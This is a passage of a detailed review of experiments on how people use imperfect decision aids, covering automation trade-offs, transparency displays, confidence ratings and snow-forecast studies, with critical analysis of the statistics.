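An experiment Wickens describes in the NASA talk shows the pattern. Participants steered a simulated robotic arm towards a target while keeping it away from a table and a no-fly zone, which was hard because they had to combine three camera views. They did it by hand, with an orange guidance line to follow, or with an autopilot that flew the arm along the line. After several hours of practice and six trials with perfect automation, the seventh trial used wrong coordinates, so the line led into the table. The warning of nearby hazards also failed on that trial.

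When the coordinates were right, the autopilot gave the best speed and accuracy, followed by the guidance line and then manual control. On the failure trial, the arm hit the table or entered the no-fly zone most often when people used the autopilot. The guidance line kept most of its advantage over manual control with little added downside. However, the failure result rests on one trial per person, because each participant can have only one first failure.

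Leidheiser's participants, by contrast, knew that the aid was imperfect and met 32 faulty trials each, so errors were ordinary events for them. This may partly explain why the decision aid did them no extra harm when it was wrong. It can't be the whole explanation, because Rovira's participants also met repeated errors, and wrong advice did do them extra harm.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled fewer than twenty experiments that had varied the degree of automation. Their meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, found that as the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved, but performance after failures and situation awareness (an operator's grasp of what is happening and what it means) declined. These declines were most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, and so from informing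 operators to advising them.

This is the best single piece of evidence for preferring automation that informs. It does not follow that designers should always stop there, because the pattern is a trade-off and the balance depends on how often the automation is right. Suppose that advising rather than informing adds G percentage points to operators' accuracy when the aid is right and takes away L points when it is wrong. If the aid is right in a share r of cases, advice gives better accuracy overall when

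rG > (1 − r)L, or r > L / (G + L)

If the gain from correct advice (G) is 10 and the loss from wrong advice (L) is 40 (invented figures), the aid has to be right more than 80% of the time for advice to be better than information. In Leidheiser's data for younger adults, G was 17 and even wrong advice produced a gain of 4, so advice was better at any reliability. The formula treats every mistake as equally bad, but a designer would weight L far more heavily for an icing encounter, where one wrong command could lose the aircraft.

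The meta-analysis provides less evidence about why performance after failures gets worse. Wickens attributes it to lost situation awareness, but acknowledges that this loss was small, though statistically significant, and that a correlation between situation awareness and performance doesn't establish a cause.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) doubted that the trade-off exists outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they looked for the predicted pattern in data from professional operators in a nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. The robotic-arm participants learned their task in a few hours, whereas plant operators have years of training, work in crews and follow procedures, any of which might help them catch a failure that a novice would miss.

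Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey replied in 2020 with *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation. They objected to Jamieson and Skraaning's choice of automation and the way they assessed situation awareness, and suggested that the study may have been too small to detect an effect. They also noted that it didn't measure routine performance, and argued that the operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack pattern.

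The lack of a measure of routine performance is a serious problem, because a study can't rule out a trade-off by measuring only one side of it. A null result from a small sample is also weak evidence that there is no effect. But the reply comes from researchers defending their own model, and flaws in a field-like study don't show that the laboratory pattern holds among professionals. Sarter and Schroeder's results with pilots are some evidence that it can, at least for a person who has seconds to act and no crew to consult.

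### Seeing the data or making the decision

If the lumberjack pattern is real, people given information would recover better from errors than people given advice. But they also do more of the work, and having to choose gives them a reason to keep looking at the situation. Wickens offers two explanations for the loss of understanding at high degrees of automation: people remember poorly what they haven't done themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect, and they can't see what the automation is doing.

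The explanations lead to different designs. If operators cope badly because they have stopped acting, the remedy is to automate less, which also gives up some of the benefit when the automation works. If they cope badly because they can't see what is happening, a better display might reduce the harm from failures without reducing that benefit. Wickens hopes for this result and calls it a "free lunch".

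The robotic-arm experiment is closer to the first of these. On the failure trial, the person followed the wrong line in one condition and the autopilot followed the same line in the other. If the line stayed visible under the autopilot, as Wickens's slides suggest, both groups could see the same information, and the difference was who controlled the arm. Leidheiser's aids are a similarly flawed test of transparency, because the decision aid also displayed distances, but for three pairs instead of nine.

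Operators probably notice more when they do the task themselves because it requires their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, finds that complacency arises when several tasks compete for an operator's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. It also finds that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid's wrong advice or miss problems it doesn't report. An operator with other work to do may never look at raw data shown beside a recommendation, but one who gets only the data has to look at it to do the job.

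Some people check the underlying data even when an aid gives them a recommendation. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012), Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues gave 100 people what appears to be a version of Rovira's task. The aid made a recommendation such as "E2-A3", and people could press a button to see the distances between the recommended units and headquarters. The study compared two groups of 50 with different variants of a gene that affects the balance of dopamine and norepinephrine in the brain. With an aid that was right 80% of the time, one group pressed the button more often and was more accurate when the aid was wrong. The groups did equally well when it was right.

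This fits the idea that seeing inputs helps people catch bad advice, but doesn't establish it. Participants chose whether to press the button, and those who pressed it more may also have studied the map more closely. Findings that link single genes to behaviour have also often failed to replicate. And the button showed distances only for the recommended units, so participants still had to read the map to learn that a different pair was closer.

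Both groups were also more accurate overall with the 80%-reliable aid (89.9% and 87.6%) than without it (83.9% and 82.5%), despite its occasional bad advice. Everyone did the unaided trials first, so practice may account for some of the gain.

To separate the effect of seeing information from the effect of making the decision, an experiment has to vary the two independently. Trapsilawati's air traffic experiments varied only the information among controllers who used the aid. All of these controllers received its advice, and those who also had a side view of altitudes had a much smaller drop in performance when the aid first failed. So information can help people who are not making the decision from scratch. But the experiments did not include a failure of automation that only informs, and Wickens says that the full experiment "remains to be done".

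*Deciphering automation transparency* asked participants to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission. They had no additional information, a medium amount or a large amount, and each person worked both with and without recommendations. The information and the recommendations were both sometimes inaccurate. More information led to faster decisions, lower workload and higher trust, but it significantly improved the accuracy of people's choices only when they also had a recommendation.

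People scrutinised the system's information more closely when they had no recommendation, so the engagement that the lumberjack account describes seems to be real. That scrutiny didn't lead to significantly better choices, even though information should help most when people have nothing else, if it protects them by leaving the decision to them. Recommendations made people faster and more accurate overall but less able to tell when the system's information was wrong.

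*Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of pilots, compared recommendations with continuous support, which supplies information throughout the decision rather than a conclusion at the end. Continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when they had both kinds of support. In their comments, pilots favoured designs that help them gather information quickly over designs that mainly recommend.

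## What happened when reasons and confidence ratings were tested in the same task?

Pilots may prefer displays that help them gather information, but that preference is weak evidence that such displays help people catch bad advice. A better test keeps the aid and the task the same and changes only what people learn about the aid. Two teams have come close to this: one that included Wickens, which used a simulated ship, and one in Western Australia, which used uncrewed vehicles. Both tested the effects of telling people something about the reasons for an aid's advice, and of adding the aid's confidence ratings.

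### Telling people what a ship's aid takes into account

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, psychology students used their own computers to steer a simulated ship that was usually on course to collide with another vessel. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. Its advice appeared 16 seconds into each encounter, and students then had eight seconds to pause the action and choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. They couldn't change speed, or change course again after resuming. Each student had 40 encounters, 32 of which needed a turn.

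Students first learned two rules of the road for ships. When two ships are about to collide, the one coming from the other's left should manoeuvre while the other holds its course, and the manoeuvring ship should pass behind. For the students, passing behind generally meant turning right. In some encounters, however, turning left in front of the other ship was better. Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance*, had found that these rules strongly influenced people, who followed advice that agreed with the rules even when it reduced safety.

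Caskade recommended turning left or right by adding up penalties for each turn and choosing the lower total, much as the drone combines distance, wind and battery use. Each turn received a penalty of 0 to 1 point for each of three factors: how close the ships would pass (safety), how far the ship would stray from its original heading (efficiency) and whether the turn broke the rules. In the first experiment, the experimenters told all 72 students what the three factors were, but not how Caskade scored them. This is a limited kind of input transparency because students learned the factors but not their values, although they could see both ships on the screen.

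Caskade's advice was wrong in 4 of the 32 encounters that needed a turn, which made it 87.5% reliable. Students knew it was imperfect but didn't know the figure. They followed 61% of its correct advice to turn left, compared with 48% in the 2020 study. They followed 72% of correct turn advice overall, up from 66%, and 68% of wrong advice, down from 85%.

At face value, this result is impressive. If the instructions had merely made students more willing to follow Caskade, they would have accepted more of its bad advice as well as more of its good advice. The experimenters' explanation is also plausible. A student who knows that Caskade takes the rules into account can infer that when it recommends breaking them, safety and efficiency must have outweighed them. Without that knowledge, the student might assume that a left-turn recommendation came from a system that doesn't consider the rules.

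### Problems with the comparison

All 72 students received the same instructions, so the experiment had no control group. The comparison is with different people in an earlier study, and any other difference between the studies could explain the results.

One such difference is the algorithm. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the earlier version didn't include the rules. Suppose that under the new version a left turn costs the full point for breaking the rules and a right turn costs nothing. Caskade will then recommend a left turn only if

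(S_right + E_right) − (S_left + E_left) > 1

where S and E are the penalties for safety and efficiency. Without the rules, it would recommend left whenever this difference was above zero. If the right turn's penalties are 0.5 and 0.4 and the left turn's are 0.3 and 0.2, the difference is 0.4, so the old algorithm recommends left and the new one recommends right. Left-turn advice from the new algorithm is therefore limited to encounters where left is much better. Students may have been able to see this from the ships' positions, and would then have followed more of the advice without knowing anything about the algorithm.

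*Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance with an Imperfect Decision Aid* (Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues, 2021), the first report of this experiment, describes adding incentives along with the rules. Students' scores now depended on obeying the rules, which might have made them more eager to turn right. But Caskade based its advice on the same three things as their scores, so they had a reason to follow it whichever direction it recommended.

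The encounters themselves may also have differed. Students who rejected correct advice to turn left passed the other ship at an average distance of 43 pixels, compared with 17 in the 2020 study. For those who rejected advice to turn right, the distances were 24 and 13.5 pixels. Learning about an aid seems unlikely to make people so much safer when they ignore it.

The most serious problem is that *Transparent systems, opaque results* gives higher figures for the 2020 study in its introduction than in its results.

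| Advice | 2020 study, from the introduction | 2020 study, from the results | New experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 63% followed | 48% | 61% |
| Turn right | 89% | Not given | 82% |
| All turns | 71% | 66% | 72% |
| Wrong advice | Not given | 85% | 68% |

If the right baseline for left turns is 63%, there was no improvement to explain. Both sets of figures may be genuine, because Wickens and colleagues ran two experiments in 2020 and each set may come from a different one. In one experiment the algorithm considered only safety, and in the other it also considered efficiency and the rules of the road. However, neither algorithm matches the one the later paper describes, which used safety and efficiency but not the rules.

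The 2020 study also found that people especially preferred advice that agreed with the rules when the algorithm included the rules. The later paper attributes nearly the opposite effect to including and explaining them. Both findings could be true if the explanation made the difference, but only an experiment with the same algorithm and two sets of instructions could show that.

Even in the new experiment, there is little sign that students could tell good advice from bad. The 72% appears to be an unweighted average of the figures for left and right turns. The paper's average passing distances are consistent only if about three-quarters of the correct turn advice was to turn right, in which case students followed about 77% of it. They followed 68% of the wrong advice, but each student received only four pieces of it. The paper reports that the difference between correct and wrong advice was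 not statistically significant. It is also inconsistent about safety, claiming an improvement in the discussion of the first experiment but saying in the general discussion that this was "not confirmed".

### Adding confidence ratings to the ship's aid

The second ship experiment did have a control group. All 56 students learned which factors Caskade used, and half also saw how confident it was in each recommendation, as a percentage. The experiment therefore measures what confidence ratings add for people who already know the factors. No group saw only the ratings, so the experiment can't show which kind of information is better.

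This time Caskade gave wrong advice in 8 of the 32 encounters that needed a turn, mostly when the two turns were about equally safe. The experimenters sorted the encounters by difficulty and set the confidence ratings to match.

| Encounters | Displayed confidence | Advice correct | Advice followed (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| 11 moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
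| 12 difficult | 65–69% | 58% | 64% |

Students with the confidence ratings followed 75.3% of the turn advice and those without followed 72.2%, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A Bayes factor of 0.32 means the data were about three times as likely if the confidence ratings made no difference as if they made one. Average passing distances and trust ratings didn't differ reliably either. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) had already reported in *When Transparency Fails* that the confidence ratings didn't improve compliance or safety, but that paper was a shorter account of the same experiment, so it isn't a second null result.

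Students who saw confidence ratings followed more of the wrong advice (60.6%) than students who did not (51.3%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect of showing ratings could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points fewer to 26 points more, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether ratings help people reject bad advice.

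The confidence ratings were also poor. Caskade's true accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%, but its displayed confidence ranged only from 65% to 80%. Its displayed confidence was too low in easy encounters, where it was never wrong, and too high in difficult ones. A student who saw 68% in one encounter and 76% in the next had little reason to treat them differently. The result is fair evidence against showing badly scaled percentages in a narrow range, but much weaker evidence against output transparency.

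Students also followed less advice when encounters were harder. The experimenters had expected them to follow more, because people might rely on the aid when they were struggling. They suggest that students lost trust after seeing Caskade make mistakes in hard encounters, and may have been overconfident about handling those encounters themselves. Both explanations require that students could tell which encounters were hard without the ratings, and they probably could, since the screen showed both ships approaching. If so, the confidence rating mostly repeated what an attentive student had already seen.

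### When following wrong advice is safer

The second ship experiment raises doubts about what "wrong" advice meant because, oddly, rejecting it was much more dangerous than following it. Students passed the other ship at an average distance of about 57 pixels when they followed wrong advice and about 21 pixels when they rejected it.

Caskade's advice counted as wrong if it opposed the turn with the best combined score for safety, efficiency and the rules. Some of the wrong advice may therefore have been safe but inefficient or against the rules. That would be a real example of the problem with giving a decision aid a single reliability figure. Alternatively, the table may contain an error. Either way, it would be rash to assume that every rejection of wrong advice in this experiment was a good decision.

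The experimenters also wanted compliance to come closer to Caskade's reliability. They regarded 72% compliance in the first experiment as too low for an aid that was 87.5% reliable. But matching the two percentages is a bad target. If someone follows a share a of the advice without any idea which pieces are right, and the aid's reliability is r, their chance of choosing the correct one of two turns is

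ra + (1 − r)(1 − a)

If a and r are both 0.875, people have about a 78% chance of being right. They would be right 87.5% of the time if they always followed the advice. Rejecting advice helps only if they reject the advice that is wrong, and the vehicle experiment measured much better whether people do this.

### Two displays for the same vehicles

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment in which 131 students each chose between two uncrewed vehicles on 200 missions. The better vehicle was determined by a weighted comparison of travel time, fuel consumption and discoverability, adjusted for up to three environmental factors, such as rain. An aid called the Recommender labelled its choice Plan A and the other vehicle Plan B. It was right on 75% of missions. Students had 25 seconds to choose and then learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

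Every student used each of two displays for 100 missions. The experimenters based the displays on a three-level model of transparency that Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014 and named after situation awareness. Level 1 covers the system's goals and what it proposes, Level 2 adds its reasoning, and Level 3 adds the outcome it expects.

The levels don't match the division between inputs and outputs. Level 2 covers the inputs and the rule the system applies to them. Level 3 covers the expected results, and *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) also includes how uncertain those results are. Confidence ratings would fit in Level 3 too, but the vehicle experimenters tested them separately.

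The "low transparency" display corresponded roughly to Level 1. It had a table with taller rows for the capabilities that the Recommender had ranked as more important. The "high transparency" display included all three levels. It showed the Recommender's factors, adjustments and scores as bar graphs, stated which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each capability, and put a green border around that vehicle's bar.

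Even with the low-transparency display, students had everything they needed to work out the right answer themselves. With both displays, a map and a list of alerts showed the vehicles' capabilities and the environmental factors, and a separate window showed the weights. The fuller display added the Recommender's own version of those data and its calculations, so students could compare the two versions.

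For example, suppose that travel time has 80% of the weight. Vehicle 1 would take 30 minutes and vehicle 2 would take 35, but a storm in vehicle 1's path adds 10 minutes, so vehicle 2 is quicker. If the Recommender misses the storm, it will recommend vehicle 1. With the basic display, a student has to add the 10 minutes to discover the mistake. With the fuller display, they can also notice that the map shows a storm and the graph for vehicle 1 doesn't. (The figures are invented, but the Recommender did make this kind of error. It also sometimes included a factor and got the amount wrong.)

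On 10% of the missions where the Recommender chose correctly, it still made an error too small to change the answer. The experimenters included these errors so that students had to judge whether a mistake mattered and couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they found one.

### What the fuller display changed

Half of the students, more or less, also received confidence labels. These are the average results for the 64 who didn't.

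| Measure | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |

(One table in the paper gives the overall rates for accepted correct advice the other way round, but its text and detailed figures agree that the fuller display raised them.)

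Students also rated their workload lower and their trust in the Recommender higher with the fuller display. They decided about a second faster with it because it did some of the arithmetic for them, whereas the full list of distances slowed Leidheiser's participants.

To find overall accuracy, we can weight the two rates by how often the Recommender was right:

Basic: 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.8175

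Fuller: 0.75 × 0.91 + 0.25 × 0.73 = 0.865

With the fuller display, students therefore made about 4.75 more correct decisions per 100 missions, 4.5 from accepting good advice and only 0.25 from rejecting bad advice. Students accepted about seven out of 25 pieces of wrong advice with either display.

The fuller display made students more willing to accept advice, but it also made them better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted 91% of the good advice. If their judgement had not improved, the group averages imply that they would also have accepted about 39% of the bad advice, but they accepted 27%. The improvement offset their greater willingness to agree, so the share of bad advice they accepted barely changed.

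Nor is greater willingness to agree necessarily a fault with an aid that is usually right, although the paper warns that more transparency may lead people to over-rely on incorrect advice. In the standard signal-detection model, the best response bias for someone who wants as many correct decisions as possible is

c = −ln[p / (1 − p)] / d′

where p is the aid's reliability. With p at 0.75, the best c is about −0.61 for the basic display and −0.50 for the fuller one. Students' actual averages were −0.23 and −0.40, so they agreed too little with both displays, and the fuller one brought them closer to the ideal.

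This assumes that accepting wrong advice is no worse than rejecting correct advice. If it is three times as bad, the best c for an aid that is right three times in four is zero, and the fuller display pushed students in the wrong direction. Accepting wrong advice is probably not that much worse when it means sending a slightly slower vehicle, but it would be if it meant steering a ship into another vessel.

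Students did not always choose more accurately with advice than without it. In 20 practice missions without advice, the students in this group chose correctly 84% of the time. With advice, they scored about 82% using the basic display and 2.5 points above their unaided score using the fuller one. The group with confidence labels scored 82% in practice, about 83% with the basic display and 86.5% with the fuller one.

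These comparisons probably make the aid look better than it was, because the practice missions came first and students were still learning. After another hundred missions, they might have scored above 84% on their own. The aid did save time, since correct decisions in practice took about 14 seconds. But it was right less often than the students, who would have scored 75% if they had accepted all of its advice. It therefore had little to offer them unless they could see when it was wrong.

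### What the confidence labels changed

For 67 of the students, the Recommender also showed a confidence label on each mission, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The experimenters explained that these meant 90% and 60% confidence, which matched how often the advice was right. Each label appeared on half of the missions, and 80% of the wrong advice carried the lower one. This was a much better confidence rating than the one given to students in the ship task.

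Overall, students with and without labels had almost the same accuracy, speed, workload and trust. But the students who had labels did use them, as their results for each label show.

| Measure | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 60% | 90% |
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |

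When the Recommender's confidence was labelled high, students agreed with it more readily, decided faster and found the work easier, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. The paper attributes the lack of an overall effect to the two labels being equally common, so that the changes they produced roughly cancelled out. It suggests that a rare low-confidence label might have more effect, which seems worth testing.

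A simpler reason to expect little from these labels is that they couldn't have helped much, even if they were perfectly accurate and people used them perfectly. According to the signal-detection model, someone with a d′ of 2, about the average in this experiment, who always uses the best possible response bias would be right on 87.3% of missions without labels. With labels, they could agree more readily at 90% confidence and less readily at 60%, which would raise their accuracy to 88.8%, a gain of only 1.5 percentage points.

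The gain is small because neither label is a reason to reject advice outright. At 60% confidence, the Recommender's choice is still more likely to be right than the alternative, so a student with no other information should accept it. The label matters only when a student's own assessment is nearly balanced between the two options. The paper points out that, by contrast, the low-confidence advice in McGuirl and Sarter's icing study was right only 25% of the time, so people could do well by reversing it.

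The students didn't use the labels perfectly, either. For someone with a d′ of 2, the best c is about −0.20 at 60% reliability and −1.10 at 90%. Students averaged −0.23 with the lower label, close to the best value, but −0.53 with the higher label, only about half the best value. They still rejected 9% of the correct advice that came with 90% confidence, so they made about four fewer good decisions in every 50 such missions.

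That isn't foolish if they disliked being misled by the machine more than making their own mistakes, or if they didn't quite believe the 90%. But it means that the labels' failure to improve results is as much evidence about the task as about confidence information. A rating that sometimes fell well below 50% could have changed far more decisions.

### Did the two kinds of information help each other?

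The vehicle experiment could also test whether a low-confidence label prompts people to study the reasons for the advice. If it does, the fuller display should have helped people most when the labels were present, especially in rejecting bad advice.

Students rejected about as much wrong advice with the basic display (72%) as with the fuller one (73%), whether or not they had labels. Among students with labels, the fuller display didn't help more on low-confidence missions than on high-confidence ones. The one exception was how hard the missions felt, which the fuller display affected little on low-confidence missions and more on high-confidence missions.

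The two kinds of information might partly replace each other, though the evidence is weak. With the basic display, students with labels accepted 87% of correct advice and students without them accepted 85%. With the fuller display, both groups accepted 91%. This pattern was borderline significant (p = .05), and the experimenters ran many tests, so it may well be due to chance.

Students took longer over missions with a low-confidence label, but they may have been checking the graphs more carefully or just hesitating. They had time to check, since correct decisions usually took less than half of the 25 seconds available. The experimenters didn't track the students' eyes, so it isn't clear which parts of the display they used.

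### Which part of the fuller display helped?

Of the information the fuller display added, only the environmental factors and perhaps the adjustments for them are inputs. The scores are projected results, and the verdicts on which vehicle was better for each capability are conclusions. Students saw all of this information or none of it, so the improvement can't be attributed to input transparency alone.

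Some of these parts may have worked against others. In the example with the missed storm, a careful student could find the mistake more easily because there was no storm symbol above vehicle 1's bar. But the bar would also have a green border, because the Recommender had calculated that vehicle 1 was quicker. A student in a hurry could glance at the borders, see that they mostly favoured Plan A, and agree. This would be fast and usually right, but the student would also accept the advice when it was wrong. That could explain why students accepted more correct advice and decided faster without rejecting more wrong advice, though the experiment didn't test this.

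A version with the symbols but no borders would be informative. Neither team asked students to predict an aid's advice before seeing it, so neither tested whether input transparency makes a system's next action easier to predict.

The benefit of the fuller display is also less dependable than one experiment suggests. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more experiments with the vehicle task, using an aid that was right 80% of the time. Neither found a statistically significant overall gain in d′ from the fuller display. In the first, 73 students completed missions with the two displays in a random order and had six seconds to preview part of each mission. The researchers suspected that the random order and the preview had made the fuller display less useful, so they removed both for the second experiment, with 88 students. The overall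 test still fell slightly short of significance (p = .07).

The second experiment hints that the fuller display helps more after practice. In the first block of 50 missions, students using the fuller display were no better at telling good advice from bad than students using the basic one. In the last block, students using the fuller display were clearly better. These comparisons involved only about 30 students per display, but the result is plausible, because people have to learn what the bars, symbols and numbers mean, and which are worth checking, before the display can help.

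Tatasciore and colleagues then combined six experiments that used the same or a very similar task. On average, the fuller display raised d′ and the acceptance of correct advice, sped up correct decisions and increased the bias towards agreeing. It did not increase the rejection of wrong advice. This matches the 2024 experiment, and the evidence now comes from several groups of students, although they all did much the same task for the same laboratory.

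The two newer experiments also let students choose their display for some missions. Choosing the fuller display had no penalty beyond the effort of reading it, but students chose it for only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the first experiment, they tended to choose it for missions they had rated as harder. Having a choice did not improve their decisions compared with either fixed display. Of the 88 students in the second experiment, 21 never asked to see the Recommender's reasoning.

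## Can seeing the inputs show that the system is wrong?

A student who never opened the fuller display couldn't have used it to notice a missing storm symbol, but opening it would not have helped with some errors. An automated system can be wrong because it mishandles its inputs, or because the inputs, even when handled correctly, don't determine what will happen.

Suppose a weather service predicts snowfall from the temperature, the humidity, the air pressure and whether the wind is carrying a storm towards the town. One evening the air is cold and humid, the pressure is low and the storm is on course, so the service forecasts eight inches. Overnight the wind changes and only two inches fall, which is a noise error. A school official who had looked at these inputs would have found four good reasons to expect heavy snow and closed the school with more confidence than someone who saw only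 the forecast.

On another evening the data are the same, but a programming fault causes a calculation error. The service treats −5 °C as 5 °C, so it forecasts one inch of snow, and eight inches fall. An official who saw only the forecast would keep the school open, but one who also saw the data might wonder why a cold, wet storm heading straight for the town would bring so little snow.

Let x be the inputs, f(x) the system's advice, g(x) the best advice anyone could derive from those inputs, and y the advice that turns out to be right.

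Calculation error: f(x) ≠ g(x)

Noise error: f(x) = g(x), but g(x) ≠ y

An operator who sees x and can work out g(x), at least roughly, can catch a calculation error. Predicting what the system will do takes different knowledge, because it requires f, the rule the system really follows. A failed prediction can expose the fault. If the rescue drone's screen shows the north beacon as nearest and the drone turns east, an operator who expected it to fly north has good reason to intervene.

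Seeing the inputs can show that a noise error could easily occur, but not whether one has. If two signs pointed to heavy snow and two to light snow, the official would know that the forecast could easily be wrong, just as the drone's operator does on seeing 410 m and 420 m. But the official would not know what to replace the forecast with. A faulty thermometer is just as hard to catch, because the display shows the same wrong reading that the forecast uses, as with the wrong distances in Leidheiser's table.

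*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment on language models with a similar result. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people overrelied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

### Snow forecasts with and without the weather data

Short tested both kinds of error in the school-closing task, with 208 students in one experiment and 163 in another. The analysis left out a few students whose decisions were right no more than half the time. Each student made 20 decisions, ten with a fictional weather service that gave only its forecast and ten with a different service that also showed its data. Both services were 70% reliable for some students and 90% reliable for the rest. Nobody told the students these figures, but after each decision they learned how much snow had fallen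 and whether the forecast had pointed to the right choice.

The data consisted of icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, each red if the reading favoured heavy snow and black if it favoured light snow. A map showed the school, the storm and the wind direction, and students had to judge for themselves whether the storm would arrive. The more of these four signs favoured heavy snow, the more snow the display represented.

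In the first experiment, the signs always matched the forecast, so when the forecast was wrong, the signs were misleading in the same way, as they would be with a noise error. The second experiment used the same task, but its signs matched the snow that later fell. A wrong forecast therefore conflicted with its own data, as it would after a calculation error. The table shows how adding the data changed the results.

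| Measure | Noise errors | Calculation errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in each forecast, before deciding | Higher | Higher |
| Trust in each forecast, after seeing the snowfall | Higher | Higher |
| Trust in the service after ten forecasts | No significant change (p = .41) | Higher |
| Dependence (forecasts followed) | No significant change (p = .82) | Lower |
| Accuracy (correct decisions) | Lower | No significant change (p = .29) |

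The changes listed as higher or lower were all highly significant (p < .001).

Greater reliability had more consistent effects. In both experiments, students with the more reliable services followed more forecasts, made more correct decisions and trusted the services more at the end. They followed about 90% of the forecasts from the 90%-reliable services. Students with the 70%-reliable services followed about 85% in the first experiment and 82% in the second.

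In the first experiment, students trusted individual forecasts more when they saw the weather data, even though the data could not help anyone identify a wrong forecast. This should concern designers, because seeing several signs that agree with a forecast makes it more persuasive, even when the signs and the forecast are all wrong. The extra trust had gone by the end of the ten forecasts, perhaps because students had seen the service make mistakes.

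Students also liked seeing the data whether or not it was useful. In the first experiment, about 78% preferred the service that displayed it, and 84% did in the second. More than half in each experiment thought this service made more accurate forecasts, although the two services were equally reliable.

### Did students notice the calculation errors?

In the second experiment, students who saw the data followed fewer forecasts but were no more accurate overall. Short concludes that the data did not let them detect when the forecast was about to be wrong, but the figures allow a slightly more hopeful reading. Because the school could only open or close, rejecting a wrong forecast always led to a correct decision, and rejecting a right one led to an error. If accuracy stayed about the same while rejections increased, roughly half of the extra rejections were of wrong forecasts. If students had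 rejected forecasts at random, only 30% of the rejected forecasts would have been wrong at 70% reliability, and 10% at 90% reliability. Students may therefore have noticed some of the conflicts, though the accuracy estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

Conflicts between the forecast and the data were hard to notice. Two signs of heavy snow represented four to six inches, and three represented six to eight. The same two signs could therefore accompany four inches, when the school should open, or six inches, when it should close. Every wrong forecast was off by exactly two inches, so a forecast of six inches when four were coming might conflict with the data by one sign or by none. Nobody explained this scheme to the students, and several said the display was confusing. A larger error, such as a forecast of one inch beside signs of a blizzard, would be much easier to notice.

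The forecasts that came with data were also different from those that came without it, and this matters because students were wary of forecasts of exactly six inches. Imagine a student who ignores the data, keeps the school open whenever the forecast is six inches, and follows every other forecast. Using the forecasts and snowfalls that the thesis lists, this student would make the following number of correct decisions:

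| Reliability of the services | Forecasts without data | Forecasts with data |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| 70% | 8 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |

This student never looks at the data but still does worse when it is on the screen. At 90% reliability, for example, one of the two six-inch forecasts shown without data was wrong, so distrusting both was no worse overall than trusting both. Both six-inch forecasts shown with data were right, so distrusting them was a mistake both times.

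Real students tended to reject six-inch forecasts, though not every one. The drop in accuracy in the first experiment may therefore come partly or wholly from the choice of forecasts. The second experiment had the same imbalance but no drop, which hints that data exposing the errors helped somewhat. This evidence is tentative because the difference in accuracy between the two experiments was not statistically significant (p = .07).

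### Forecasts close to six inches

The clearest result in the thesis is that the further a forecast was from six inches, the more students trusted it, the more often they followed it and the more often they were right. All three effects were highly significant in both experiments. Distance from six inches explained 31% of the variation in dependence in the first experiment and 42% in the second, while reliability and the presence of weather data together explained 4% and 9%.

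The students' caution made sense, because a forecast of one inch has to be off by five inches to cause the wrong decision, while a forecast of six has to be off by only one. All the misleading forecasts in the thesis were between four and seven inches. A forecast near the threshold is much like the drone's near-tie, except that students who knew the threshold could see the risk from the forecast itself, without being shown any inputs.

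This is useful whenever a system gives a number and a person turns it into a yes-or-no decision. It would not work if the system output only "close the school", because the person couldn't tell whether it had forecast six inches of snow or sixteen.

Short goes further and concludes that when a system is highly reliable, transparency only complicates decisions and designers can leave it out. The experiments offer little evidence for this. In the second experiment, the data raised students' final trust mainly when the service was 70% reliable, a significant difference from the 90%-reliable service (p = .02), but trust is not a measure of performance. The data's effect on dependence did not differ significantly between the two reliability levels in either experiment (p = .06 and p = .27), and neither did its effect on accuracy. Each student with a 90%-reliable service also saw only one wrong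 forecast accompanied by data, which is too few to show whether data helps people catch rare errors.

### A better and a worse Recommender

Gegoff and colleagues gave people more errors to find. In their study, 193 participants each completed 120 missions of the vehicle task, with up to 60 seconds per mission. The Recommender was 65% reliable for half the participants and 90% reliable for the rest. Participants didn't know the exact figures, but the instructions described the 65% version as "only reasonably reliable" and the 90% version as highly reliable though not perfect.

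As before, all of the Recommender's errors were calculation errors, which participants could find by checking its figures against the map.

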